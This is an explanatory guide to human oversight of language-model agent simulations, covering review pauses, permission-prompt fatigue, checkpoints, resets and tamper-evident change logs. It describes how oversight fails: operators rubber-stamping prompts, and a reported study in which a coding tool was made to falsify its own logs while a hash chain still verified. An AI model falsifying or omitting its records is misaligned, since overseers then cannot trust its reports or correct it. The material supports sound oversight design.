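Suppose one decision in ten needs changing, an operator reviewing it would notice 80% of the time, and each review takes half a minute. If discovering the problem late wastes 15 minutes, pausing for review saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 15 = 1.2 minutes on average, more than the review takes. If the operator can branch from a recent checkpoint and lose only 3 minutes, the average saving falls to 0.24 minutes, less than the review takes. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, note that feedback given after a task doesn't disrupt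 the work but can't change it either. Checkpoints largely remove that drawback, so a simulation with good branching needs fewer pauses than an agent doing real work.

The rule also applies to confirmation prompts, with p as the chance of a slip. An operator might slip once in 100 changes and notice 80% of those slips when prompted. If an overwritten branch would take two hours to recreate, a prompt then saves an average of 0.96 minutes per change and takes perhaps 0.1 minutes to answer. For an edit that takes half a minute to undo, the prompt saves only 0.004 minutes.

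The closest published model is in *When Should Users Check?* by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025). They watched eight people supervise agents and found that most followed the same sequence: check the result, search back for the first error, tell the agent how to fix it, and wait while the agent redoes the later steps. Their method estimates how long each stage takes and the chance each step goes wrong. It then works backwards from the end of the task to pick the checking points with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, the user checks after a single step with a 30% chance of failure, but later the agent runs two steps with a 15% chance each before the next check.

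Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This is a reason to check rounds 1 and 2 closely for the six firms, since a fault there can affect eight or nine later rounds.

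The model assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong, which suits repairs but not choices between valid offers. It also assumes that users never misjudge a step they check, whereas the rule above uses d to account for missed errors.

Operators can update p as they go. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting each step's successes and failures, starting from an informed guess. An operator who expects one fault in ten could begin with imaginary counts of nine sound decisions and one faulty one. After 30 sound decisions in a row, the estimate falls to 1 in 40. At that rate a pause saves only 0.3 minutes, so the operator can stop reviewing every decision. Occasional checks are still worthwhile because without them nobody would notice if the fault rate rose.

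Counting lost minutes leaves out some harms. If nobody finds a fault, no time is lost, but the run may support a false conclusion. Actions outside the simulation can also do harm that can't sensibly be measured in minutes. Zhou and colleagues propose studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

### Habitual approval

The hardest number to estimate is d. The evidence comes from people supervising working agents, mostly coding assistants, and not from simulations.

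Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a prepared environment where they had nothing of their own to lose.

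With d at 5%, and p and L as before, a pause saves less than five seconds on average. It might still satisfy the rule, because a reflexive click takes only a second or two, but the operator would catch almost nothing. The rule treats each pause as independent, though each extra prompt may make the operator less attentive to the next.

People describe their own behavior somewhat more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that people pay more attention to prompts if the program reserves them for serious events.

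An operator's confidence is a poor guide to d. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents missed defects even though they ran tests and inspected outputs, and they were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many. A colleague can measure d directly by garbling 20 offers in a practice run and counting how many the operator catches.

People do much better when reviewing is their only job. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 agent actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user might allow an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent might later ask to send a harmless-looking file it had built from the raw invoices. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group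 saw a different kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Violations blocked | Legitimate actions blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Also stating the consequence was associated with a further drop of 7.9 percentage points in violations approved, after adjustment, but this could be due to chance because the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

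If we put these figures into the rule with p at 0.1, the short prompt saves time overall when discovering a fault late would waste more than about 6 minutes. The longer prompt, which includes the consequence, saves time above about 7 minutes. Above about 9 minutes, it saves more time than the short prompt because it catches more faults.

The rule does not account for the legitimate actions that operators block, which the table reports in a separate column. Suppose an operator with the best prompt reviews 100 decisions, 10 of them faulty. At the study's rates, the operator would catch about 8 of the faulty decisions and wrongly change about 13 of the sound ones. The true figures would differ, since people probably reject more requests when they expect half of them to be bad. But in a simulation a needless override is itself a fault, so an operator who is unsure about a decision should usually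 leave it alone.

### Previewing the consequences

Decisions would be easier to judge if people knew what they would lead to. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose that agents show people several simulated futures before they commit to an action. In their example, an agent planning a trip suggests a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The preview shows that this flight carries a 30% risk of delay, while a later one costs $50 more and has no such risk. It also shows a flight into a different airport, which the traveller hadn't considered.

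A designer has to choose how far ahead to look, how many futures to show and in how much detail. He and Lim acknowledge that previews become less certain as they get longer, that comparing many futures is tiring, and that a language model asked to imagine the future may invent events or be too optimistic. They illustrate the idea with scenarios and report no user study.

A simulation can avoid relying on an inaccurate forecaster by running the market itself from the checkpoint, with the same rules and models. Chance remains a problem, because each preview is a single random run. Suppose A survives to round 10 in 60% of runs when B accepts its offer and in 40% when B refuses, and the operator previews each reply once. A survives in both previews or neither in 48% of such pairs, only after acceptance in 36%, and only after refusal in 16%. When the two previews differ, the worse reply for A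 therefore looks better nearly a third of the time. Even with 20 previews of each reply, A would survive more often after a refusal in about 7% of comparisons.

Some consequences are certain, such as B's lack of room for C once it accepts A. The prompt should state these as facts and separate them from preview results. The consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' study were factual in this way because they described recorded events and the pending action. However, they did not reduce approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such cases with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so each statement should link to the events behind it.

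An operator who has previewed how a run ends will also find it harder to apply the same standard to every firm, so it's better to decide on repairs without a preview. Previews are more useful before a broad change, such as a new partner limit, because one short trial may show that the change breaks the market. If the operator previews several futures and continues with the one they like best, they have selected the result, so the change log should include the discarded previews.

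### Defaults, time limits and batches

A program that pauses needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. If it lets B's refusal stand after 60 seconds, B has made the decision. If it cancels the refusal, it changes the run although nobody has judged the reply. Inside the simulation, the agent's decision should stand and be recorded as "not reviewed" rather than "approved". Actions outside the simulation should not go ahead if nobody answers. Claude Code's auto mode follows a similar principle. It asks a person after the automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if there is nobody to ask.

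Short time limits leave more decisions to the agents. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median review with a consequence statement took 33 seconds, so a 20-second limit would have cut off more than half of those reviews.

Batch approval has a similar effect. If each decision has a 10% chance of being faulty, a batch of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one fault, but the operator may give it no more attention than a single decision. The operator should at least be able to reject one decision and keep the other nine.

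It may work better for operators to approve an agent's plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual permission requests, although some users who reject a plan may only want to refine it. But an operator who approves B's plan to "find a partner that delivers reliably" still leaves B to choose the partner.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that standing approvals, such as "always allow" settings, reduce fatigue but silently widen what an agent may do. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

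Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked about every action. Another first set rules (allow, ask or never) for four categories, such as spending money. This second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Its members saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, though Yan didn't test this. The comparison is also imperfect, because the rules determined which prompts people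 saw and Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group that set rules.

### How a pause can change the run

A pause should stop every firm and the simulated clock at the same time. If the program holds back only B's reply while the other firms continue, A's offer may expire before B can answer it, and the operator's reading speed then affects the market. As with edited messages, nothing the agents read should mention the operator's review.

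The software that pauses a run can also alter it in less obvious ways. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves its state at a pause and waits indefinitely for an answer. When the answer arrives, the program restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, according to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind the toolkit. If that step calls B's model and then pauses, the model will write a second reply after the operator approves the first, so the market could receive an acceptance when the operator had approved a refusal. Code that sends A's offer before the pause could also send it twice.

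In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer named Setu described this problem with work that was meant to run only once so that a person could verify it. The workaround is to split the step in two: the first generates and saves B's reply, and the second pauses and delivers the saved text. If several firms are waiting for approval at once, the program also has to match each answer to its pause by identifier.

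In AutoGen, an agent that stands in for the user pauses the whole team until the person replies. Microsoft's *human in the loop* guide warns that this puts the team in a state that cannot be saved or resumed, and recommends it only for short interactions such as clicking an approval button. An operator who may need longer should save a checkpoint before the pause begins.

To test the mechanism, the operator can approve 20 of B's replies unchanged and compare each with the message that A receives. A repeated model call would leave B's overall refusal rate about the same, because the second reply comes from the same model and prompt, so comparing refusal rates with and without pauses would not reveal it.

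## Resetting a run and branching from an earlier point

Suppose the operator made B accept A in round 4 and discovers in round 7 that C's memory still lists B as a partner. C has waited three rounds for goods that B will never send, so the operator wants to go back and do the override properly. Many programs have a command for this, called "reset", "rewind" or "restore", but it can do any of four different things.

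### Four operations called "reset"

| Operation | What the operator gets in round 7 | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the last change | The round 7 market without the operator's latest edit | The operator notices a slip before the run continues | Firms have already reacted to the edit |
| Return one agent to an earlier state | B as it was in round 4, among five firms in round 7 | The operator wants to know how much B's memory matters | B and its partners disagree about the past |
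| Return the whole run | All six firms and the market as they were in round 4 | The operator wants to try a different decision | The checkpoint leaves something out |
| Start again from the beginning | Round 1 with the original settings | The set-up itself was wrong | B may never face the same choice |

Undoing an override works only until an agent acts on the change. In round 7, deleting the override would correct the partner lists, but A and B would still have three rounds of joint profit, and C would still have spent three rounds waiting.

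Coding tools commonly let users return a single agent to an earlier point. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can restore the files, the conversation or both, so they can discard faulty code but keep the discussion that exposed the fault. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and warned about restoring only part of an agent's state. For example, an agent can keep a passing test result after its files have gone back to an untested version. In the market, resetting only B would create a situation that no ordinary run could produce, in which A remembered three rounds as B's partner but B treated A as a firm it had never worked with.

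If the operator restarts from the beginning, B might reach round 4 without D as a partner, or without an offer from C. To study the choice between A and C, the operator needs to reset the whole run to round 4.

The operator also needs to know whether the run will return to the point before or after a decision. In the Agent Development Kit, Google's toolkit for building agents, the user names the first request to undo. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, someone who wants the state after the first of three requests must name the second. An operator who reads the command as "go to round 4" could return the run to a point after B's reply. Labels such as "before B answers A and C" prevent this mistake.

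### Keeping the original run

A reset can overwrite the later rounds or keep them and start a separate branch. When ChronoMem, a memory system for agents by Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), restores an earlier version of the memory, it deletes every later version. LangGraph's command for editing a past state instead creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original history intact, according to LangChain.

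Branching from an earlier point is safer than overwriting the run, because overwriting deletes the later rounds and a replay probably won't reproduce them. An operator who branches from the wrong point loses only a few minutes and still has the original run. Overwriting also hides selection, because an operator who erases three disappointing continuations and keeps the fourth leaves a record that looks like a single run.

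Google's toolkit keeps the undone requests in its log and leaves them out of later prompts. Operators can still read the log, but to continue the old run they also need its checkpoints. *SocioVerse2* copies the study's whole workspace for each version, including code, data, trajectory and reports, so that researchers can inspect or rerun any earlier version.

Branches take up storage, and some programs delete old checkpoints automatically. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one. A study can last longer than that, so the operator should check this setting before the first run.

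### How AGDebugger resets a team of agents

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers return to any message in a team's conversation. A reset works as follows:

1. An agent sends a message, which joins a central queue.
2. Before the program processes the message, it calls a function named save_state for each agent and stores the results as a checkpoint.
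3. Later, the user edits that message, or leaves it unchanged and presses the reset button to try again.
4. The program opens a new session, which is AGDebugger's term for a branch, and calls load_state to give each agent the state it had just before the message.
5. The message goes back into the queue, and the agents continue from there when the user resumes the run.

Every edit creates a new session. Sessions share the messages and checkpoints from before they split, which saves storage. On screen, each session is a column of small rectangles, one per message, with the columns lined up so the user can see where the sessions diverge.

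AGDebugger restores state only approximately, a policy that Epperson and colleagues call "good enough". Each agent's developer decides how much to save. For the agent that browses the web, a checkpoint includes details such as the page's address and scroll position, but not the scripts running on the page or anything on the website's server. After a reset, the agent is close to where it was and looks at the page again before acting.

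That is sensible for an agent looking up a fact, but riskier in a simulation that compares two branches. If a checkpoint omitted B's plan, B would write a new one after the reset, and the new plan could change B's later behaviour as much as the override did. Approximation is also harder to justify in a simulated market than in a web browser, because nearly all of the market's state is inside the program.

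### What happened when people used it

The agents in the study were solving tasks, not simulating a society. A team of five had tried and failed to answer two factual questions. One was how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season.

In the first part, six people looked for the errors in both failed runs, which contained 71 and 90 messages and more than 6,000 words each. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets for the other, and had 15 minutes for each. When they could edit messages, they read for about 10 minutes on average before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred AGDebugger.

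In the second part, eight other people received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run towards the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen added detail, such as telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading the first row, five simplified an instruction and five changed the plan. Two of the eight people got the right answer. They rated resetting 4.9 out of 5 on average, the highest score of any feature. This shows that they valued resetting, but not that it helped them succeed, because no one in this part worked without it.

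Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked. The agents might have answered differently even without the edit, and a change late in a long conversation could have little influence compared with everything the agents had already read. After several attempts, one participant resorted to writing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE" in capitals. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but resetting to the point where a problem started, and not just to where it became obvious, is worthwhile.

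The same doubt is harder to resolve in a simulation. When a task has a known answer, the operator can at least check whether the team succeeded, but there is no correct answer for whether B should accept A. The operator needs to replay the run several times from the same checkpoint to tell an effect from chance.

### What a checkpoint must hold

For the six firms, a checkpoint made just before B's reply in round 4 needs everything in this table.

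| Contents | In the market | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memories and plans | What each firm remembers and intends to do | B forgets why it wanted a new partner |
| Summaries and search indexes | B's notes on its partners, and the index that finds memories for its prompt | B recalls events from later rounds |
| Messages in transit | The offers from A and C, if B has not yet read them | A waits for an answer to an offer that B never receives |
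| Environment | Partners, free places, money, stocks, deadlines and the current round | A's offer expires at once because the clock still shows round 7 |
| Random numbers | The generator's current position as well as its starting seed | Customer demand changes for no reason connected to the override |
| Model and prompts | The model's exact version and settings, the prompt templates and the program's code | A reworded prompt looks like an effect of the override |
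| Planned interventions | Nudges that the operator has scheduled for later rounds | One branch receives a notice that the other misses |

The seed alone is not enough because it only fixes where the sequence of random numbers begins. A program that restarts from the seed in round 4 would reuse round 1's numbers.

The system must also save the checkpoint at the right moment. LangGraph normally saves between steps, but by default it treats a subgraph, a group of steps packaged together, as one step. If a designer puts B's reading, planning and replying steps in one subgraph, the operator can't return to the point between the plan and the reply. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a test system with better timing. It saves the complete state, including tools and memory, just before a simulated user replies, so that testers can try several replies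 from the same point.

All six firms should be idle during a save or a restore. Google advises against rewinding an active session because its toolkit doesn't update everything in one indivisible operation. If A sends its offer halfway through a save, the checkpoint might contain A's memory of sending it but not the offer itself.

Wu and colleagues sort existing systems by what they restore. Some, including LangGraph, restore the agent framework's records, such as messages and progress. Coding tools mostly restore project files. A few systems copy the whole virtual machine, including its files, memory and running programs. If the simulation fits on one machine, a full copy is the simplest way to avoid leaving something out. The cloud service E2B can start several new machines from one copy, and each could run a separate branch.

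SocioVerse2 branches a run by rebuilding its state at an earlier point. It starts from the same population and seed, then applies the actions stored in the original run, without calling the models, until it reaches the branching point. SocioVerse2 calls this step "replay". In one example, researchers branched an eight-step run after step 4 and added a media campaign at step 5 of the new branch. The method works because each agent's memory is a list of its own recent actions, by default from the last eight steps, which the program can reconstruct exactly. If an agent's model writes summaries of its experiences, the program has to store their text too, since the model might word them differently a second time.

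A restore can be incomplete without producing an error message. Claude Code, for example, doesn't track file changes made by shell commands and usually doesn't restore edits by its subagents. WhatIf, the stadium simulator, kept some data, such as its map of exits, in variables that several runs shared, so Li and colleagues had to reset those variables whenever someone loaded a run.

The operator can catch many omissions by comparing prompts. After a reset to round 4, B's next prompt should match the original character for character, and any difference that the operator didn't introduce is a fault in the checkpoint. The comparison can't detect faults that only matter later, such as a missing deadline for round 6, so the operator should also save the restored run immediately and compare the new checkpoint with the one it was restored from.

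### How B can remember an erased future

The most misleading omission is a memory that survives the reset. Suppose B accepted C in the original run, and the operator returns to round 4 to see whether B would choose C again:

1. In round 6 of the original run, C runs out of materials. B stores the memory "C missed its deliveries", and the program adds it to the search index.
2. The operator resets the run to round 4. The program restores the market and B's list of memories but forgets the index.
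3. When the two offers arrive, the program searches the index for anything relevant to A and C, and puts the memory from round 6 into B's prompt.
4. B refuses C and accepts A, explaining that C is unreliable.

B has used information from rounds that the reset erased, but the operator may conclude that its original choice was a close call. The operator could notice the error from B's explanation, because the delivery records for rounds 1 to 3 show that C was punctual. A leftover summary could be harder to spot. If B had written "choose partners with large stocks", the lesson would survive the reset without any mention of the event behind it.

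Documentation for real tools describes the same gap. Google's rewind restores the state of one session but not data stored for the whole application or for a user across sessions. IQ AI, which publishes a TypeScript version of the toolkit, warns that entries in memory services and search databases also remain after a rewind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, notes that a deleted fact often remains in earlier summaries. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any form of rollback.

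Telling B to ignore everything after round 4 is a poor substitute for removing it. Su, Zuo and colleagues gave agents a long history, then asked them questions to answer as if only the earlier part had happened. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they tested. The conversation score measures overlap with the correct answers, and the other score measures accuracy.

| Method | Long conversations | Retrieving facts |
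|---|---|---|
| Instruct the agent to go back, with its memory unchanged | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Show it the full history and tell it to ignore the later part | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Search for relevant memories without restoring anything | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| Restore the whole memory | 36.1% | 53.8% |

Two other models produced the same ranking. All three were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may be better at ignoring information they have. The scores also measure correct answers rather than leaks, so some failures may have had other causes. Even the full restore did poorly, probably in part because ChronoMem had to infer which version the user meant from a request in ordinary language. On the long conversations, its first choice was right only 20.5% of the time. An operator who picks a checkpoint from a list avoids that problem.

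Some recent systems deliberately carry memories back to the earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and files, then adds a note about what went wrong in the abandoned attempt. On engineering tasks, agents with this system succeeded more often than either agents that simply continued or agents that started again with notes from earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) takes a similar approach. Agents working on a task go back in order to learn from failure, but in the market the same note would give B hindsight, so an operator who borrows one of these systems should switch the notes off.

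If no suitable checkpoint exists, the operator can try to remove the faulty memory and everything that depends on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) presents a method that traces a faulty memory to the claims, plans and actions built on it, then reruns the affected steps. Restoring a complete checkpoint is more reliable, because this method needs a complete record of these connections and any missing link can leave some errors uncorrected.

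The operator can test for leaks in a practice run by telling B something harmless and unmistakable after the checkpoint, for example that A has opened a depot in an invented town called Varnholm. After the reset, the operator searches the stored text for "Varnholm", queries the memory index for A's depots, and asks a separate copy of B where A has premises. If the town appears in any of the results, the reset was incomplete.

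### What a reset cannot restore

A reset does not undo effects outside the program, such as an email that an agent has already sent, and it can repeat them. LangGraph reruns every step after the checkpoint, including requests to outside services, so if A emails a real supplier in round 5, the supplier may receive a second email from the new branch.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for a single purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to consider a different supplier. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or go ahead with the second supplier as well. To prevent this, the program has to keep a record of past authorisations that a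 reset doesn't change and the agent can't edit.

Some changes outside the simulation can be reversed. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that records a compensating action for each change an agent makes to a remote service, and carries out these actions when it returns to an earlier point. A compensating action could be cancelling an order, but the supplier may already have turned away another customer. A simulation can avoid this problem by giving the firms a simulated mailbox and bank, which a checkpoint can restore along with the rest of the market.

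Someone who played B from round 4 to round 7 will still remember C's shortage after the run is reset, so a new branch needs a different player.

A language model hosted by another company may also change or disappear. The stadium agents, for instance, ran on gpt-4.1-nano, which OpenAI hosts. If the provider withdraws a model, the operator can still watch the old run in playback but can't continue it with the same agents. With a replacement model, the operator should run both the override and the placebo replay again from the checkpoint and compare them with each other, not with the original run. Even then, a different model would have written B's history up to round 4, which could affect how B behaves. An openly available model is safer for a study that others may want to continue years later, because the researchers can store a copy with the checkpoints.

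## Recording every change

The six-firm market now has three branches: the original run, the branch in which C's memory still listed B as a partner, and the corrected one. The operator may remember which is which for a week or two, but a year later will depend on the change log, as everyone else already does.

Someone outside the project should be able to use the log and the stored trajectories to distinguish the agents' own decisions from those made by a person or the program, see what each change replaced, and rebuild every branch.

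The program's own changes are the easiest to overlook. If B's model returns text that the program can't interpret, the program may ask again or fill in a default. A default of "refuse" then enters the trajectory as B's decision, although B made none. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents in *ODD+LLM*. Of the 27 they could score on this point, 25 didn't report how often such failures happened. The log needs to include default replies and automatic nudges as well as the operator's changes.

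### The entry for B's changed reply

The table gives a full entry for the corrected override, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Operator 2, a person |
| Time | Round 4, before the program delivers B's replies; 5 May 2026, 14:20 UTC |
| Reason | What-if: does A survive to round 10 with B as its partner? Planned on 2 May, before round 1 |
| Original decision | B refused proposal 17 from A ("C delivers on time more often than A.") and accepted proposal 16 from C |
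| Replacement | B accepts proposal 17 on its original terms ("We accept your offer.") and refuses proposal 16 ("We have no room for another partner.") |
| Method | The operator wrote the message to A. B's model wrote the message to C at the first attempt. The program updated the records and memories of A, B and C |
| Who could see it | A and B: the acceptance. B and C: the refusal. All six firms: the market's notice of the partnership. No firm: this log |
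| Checkpoint | 4-1, before B answers A and C |
| Parent branch | Branch 1, the original run. This entry starts branch 3. Branch 2 holds an earlier attempt that left B in C's memory as a partner |
| Model version | example-model-2026-04-14, temperature 0.7, as in branch 1 |

The entry needs both the round and the clock time. Readers use the round to place the change in the trajectory and the clock time to work out what the operator could have known by then. For example, an operator who wrote down the reason on 2 May had not yet seen how A fared without B.

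The original decision should include B's full message, because a placebo replay has to put that text back unchanged. If the operator later finds a mistake in the entry, they should add a correction and leave the first version in place.

A name in the author field is weaker evidence than it seems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a firm whose agent logs a confirmation under an employee's account before emailing a document. The record is evidence of a confirmation under that account, but not of what the employee understood or intended.

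### Questions and commands in GOD

GOD, the control room by Luo and Guan, already keeps part of such a log. It records interventions and questions to residents in the same format, and the browser shows each record beside its step during live runs and playback. Unlike the entry above, these records don't include the author, the reason, the original decision or the parent branch.

The log should include questions, even though they don't change the town. GOD includes recent questions in the material a resident uses to answer, so an earlier question can affect a later answer. The questions also show what the operator had learned before intervening.

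Luo and Guan tested whether commands leave a usable record, not whether the residents behave like people. They completed 15 runs on a campus map, with the same 22 residents and the same model, Qwen-Plus. One run had no event. In each of the other 14, a script made an announcement, such as a volcano warning or a false rumour of a cancellation, and later ordered six residents to a named place. The script also questioned some residents before and after.

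| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Residents whose saved state included the commanded destination one step later | 78 of 84 |
| Answers about location or activity that matched the saved state | 169 of 182 |
| Answers that mentioned the event only after it had happened | 144 of 182 |
| Residents showing some trace of the event within two steps, counted once per run | 212 of 308 |

The six missing destinations all come from the run with the unreachable gymnasium. In the other 78 cases, the program saved a destination, but the resident may not have arrived. Some matches might have occurred without the order, since 23 of the 224 residents who received no order had the same destination on record, including some who were already there.

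The residents' answers about the event were least reliable after it happened. Beforehand, all 70 answers correctly left it out, but afterwards only 74 of 112 mentioned it. A program made all these checks by matching words, so the checks measure whether the records agree, not whether the residents' answers made sense.

### Issued, delivered and acted on

Two of the faults in these tests would have misled anyone who read only a list of the operator's commands. In the first, the program treated announcements as movement orders, so a reader would conclude that the residents had heard some news when the program had instructed them to go somewhere.

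The second was the staff-only notice, which the program recorded as accepted although none of its key terms appeared in the next two steps. This run lowers the overall proportion of traces, because the total includes all 22 residents although 16 never received the notice. Without this run, the proportion would be 212 of 286, or 74%.

A command therefore needs three entries. For B's acceptance of A, they could be:

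| Entry | What to store | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The operator's exact words and the type of change the program took them for | The program read an override as a nudge |
| Delivered | The prompt in which A receives the acceptance | The message arrived late or with the wrong terms |
| Acted on | B's first delivery to A, or its absence by the end of round 6 | B has gone back to C |

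The program can write the first two entries automatically. The third requires judgement, so that entry should also include the test the operator applied, as Luo and Guan do with their list of terms and two-step limit.

### Making later edits visible

Readers also need some assurance that nobody has edited the log since the run. Append-only storage helps because it accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If someone gets around the storage rules, a hash chain still makes the change detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing a single character produces a different one.

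*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, gives a typical design. Each entry has a number and stores the hash of the entry before it. The program computes the entry's own hash from these two items and the entry's contents:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n)

Suppose B's override is entry 12, and someone later changes its reason from "what-if" to "repair". The entry's contents no longer produce its stored hash. If that person replaces the hash too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 13, so they have to recompute every later entry. Someone with full control of the log can do this. The operator should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a colleague at another institution, after each session, because a rewritten chain would no longer match it.

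The same design lets the researchers delete private text, for example if a person who played B later asks to have their messages removed. The program computes the hashes from fingerprints of the text, so the researchers can still verify the chain after deleting the text itself.

A hash chain can't reveal a change that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another log of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with coding agents by giving one coding tool a hash chain and making it falsify its own records. The tool left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

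Records can be incomplete without any sabotage. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. For example, when a model sent several calls at once, the tool rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Their remedy is to keep a second record outside the program of everything that passes between the program and the model. On one set of runs, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On a different set, people who had only the program's record spotted 37% of the alterations.

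A simulation can keep a second record by sending all model calls through a separate program that stores each prompt and reply. Comparing this record with the trajectory reveals messages that no model produced, such as B's acceptance of A. Each of these overrides should have an entry in the change log. The second record would also show whether an operator sampled B's reply ten times and logged only the one they kept.

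### Describing who caused what

A chain fixes the order of the entries but not how they relate. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes those relations using entities (data), activities (processes) and agents. An agent is a person or program responsible for an activity, so the operator and firm B are both agents.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to language-model agents. In the extended version, a model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model to generate a response, which is linked to the agent responsible for it. B's original refusal would thus be linked to B through a model call, and the new acceptance would be linked to the operator through an activity called "override".

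The links lead forward from the override to the prompt in which A received the acceptance, then to A's reply and everything that used that reply. They show what A's model received, but not whether A would have acted differently if that input had been different.

Souza and colleagues applied their model to a planned system for 3D-printing metal parts, in which an AI agent chooses settings layer by layer and one bad choice can affect the layers above. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection to the printer's sensors was unfinished. The evaluation shows that such a graph can trace a decision back to its inputs, but not how well the method would work in a market where six firms read each other's messages.

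The closest precedent for recording human changes is *Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (2019). It extended PROV to record each parameter a scientist adjusted in a running computation, so the scientist could look up the effect of earlier adjustments before making another. A simulation would need to keep the same kind of record for each agent decision that a human overrides.

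Two gaps remain in this family of standards. According to *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), current provenance models record the model's call or the agent's action but not the state or assessment of the person involved. An operator can fill this gap by saving what the display showed when they decided to override. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that PROV has no direct way to record that one piece of evidence supports or contradicts another. A log would need an extension to record, for instance, that A's delivery figures contradict the reason B gave.

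### Moltbook, where nobody kept the record

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, showed why missing records are a problem. The agents' owners could give them private instructions, and a security flaw let people post as any agent, but nothing in a public post showed whether a person had asked for it. Within days of the opening, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete, and many observers took this for spontaneous machine behaviour.

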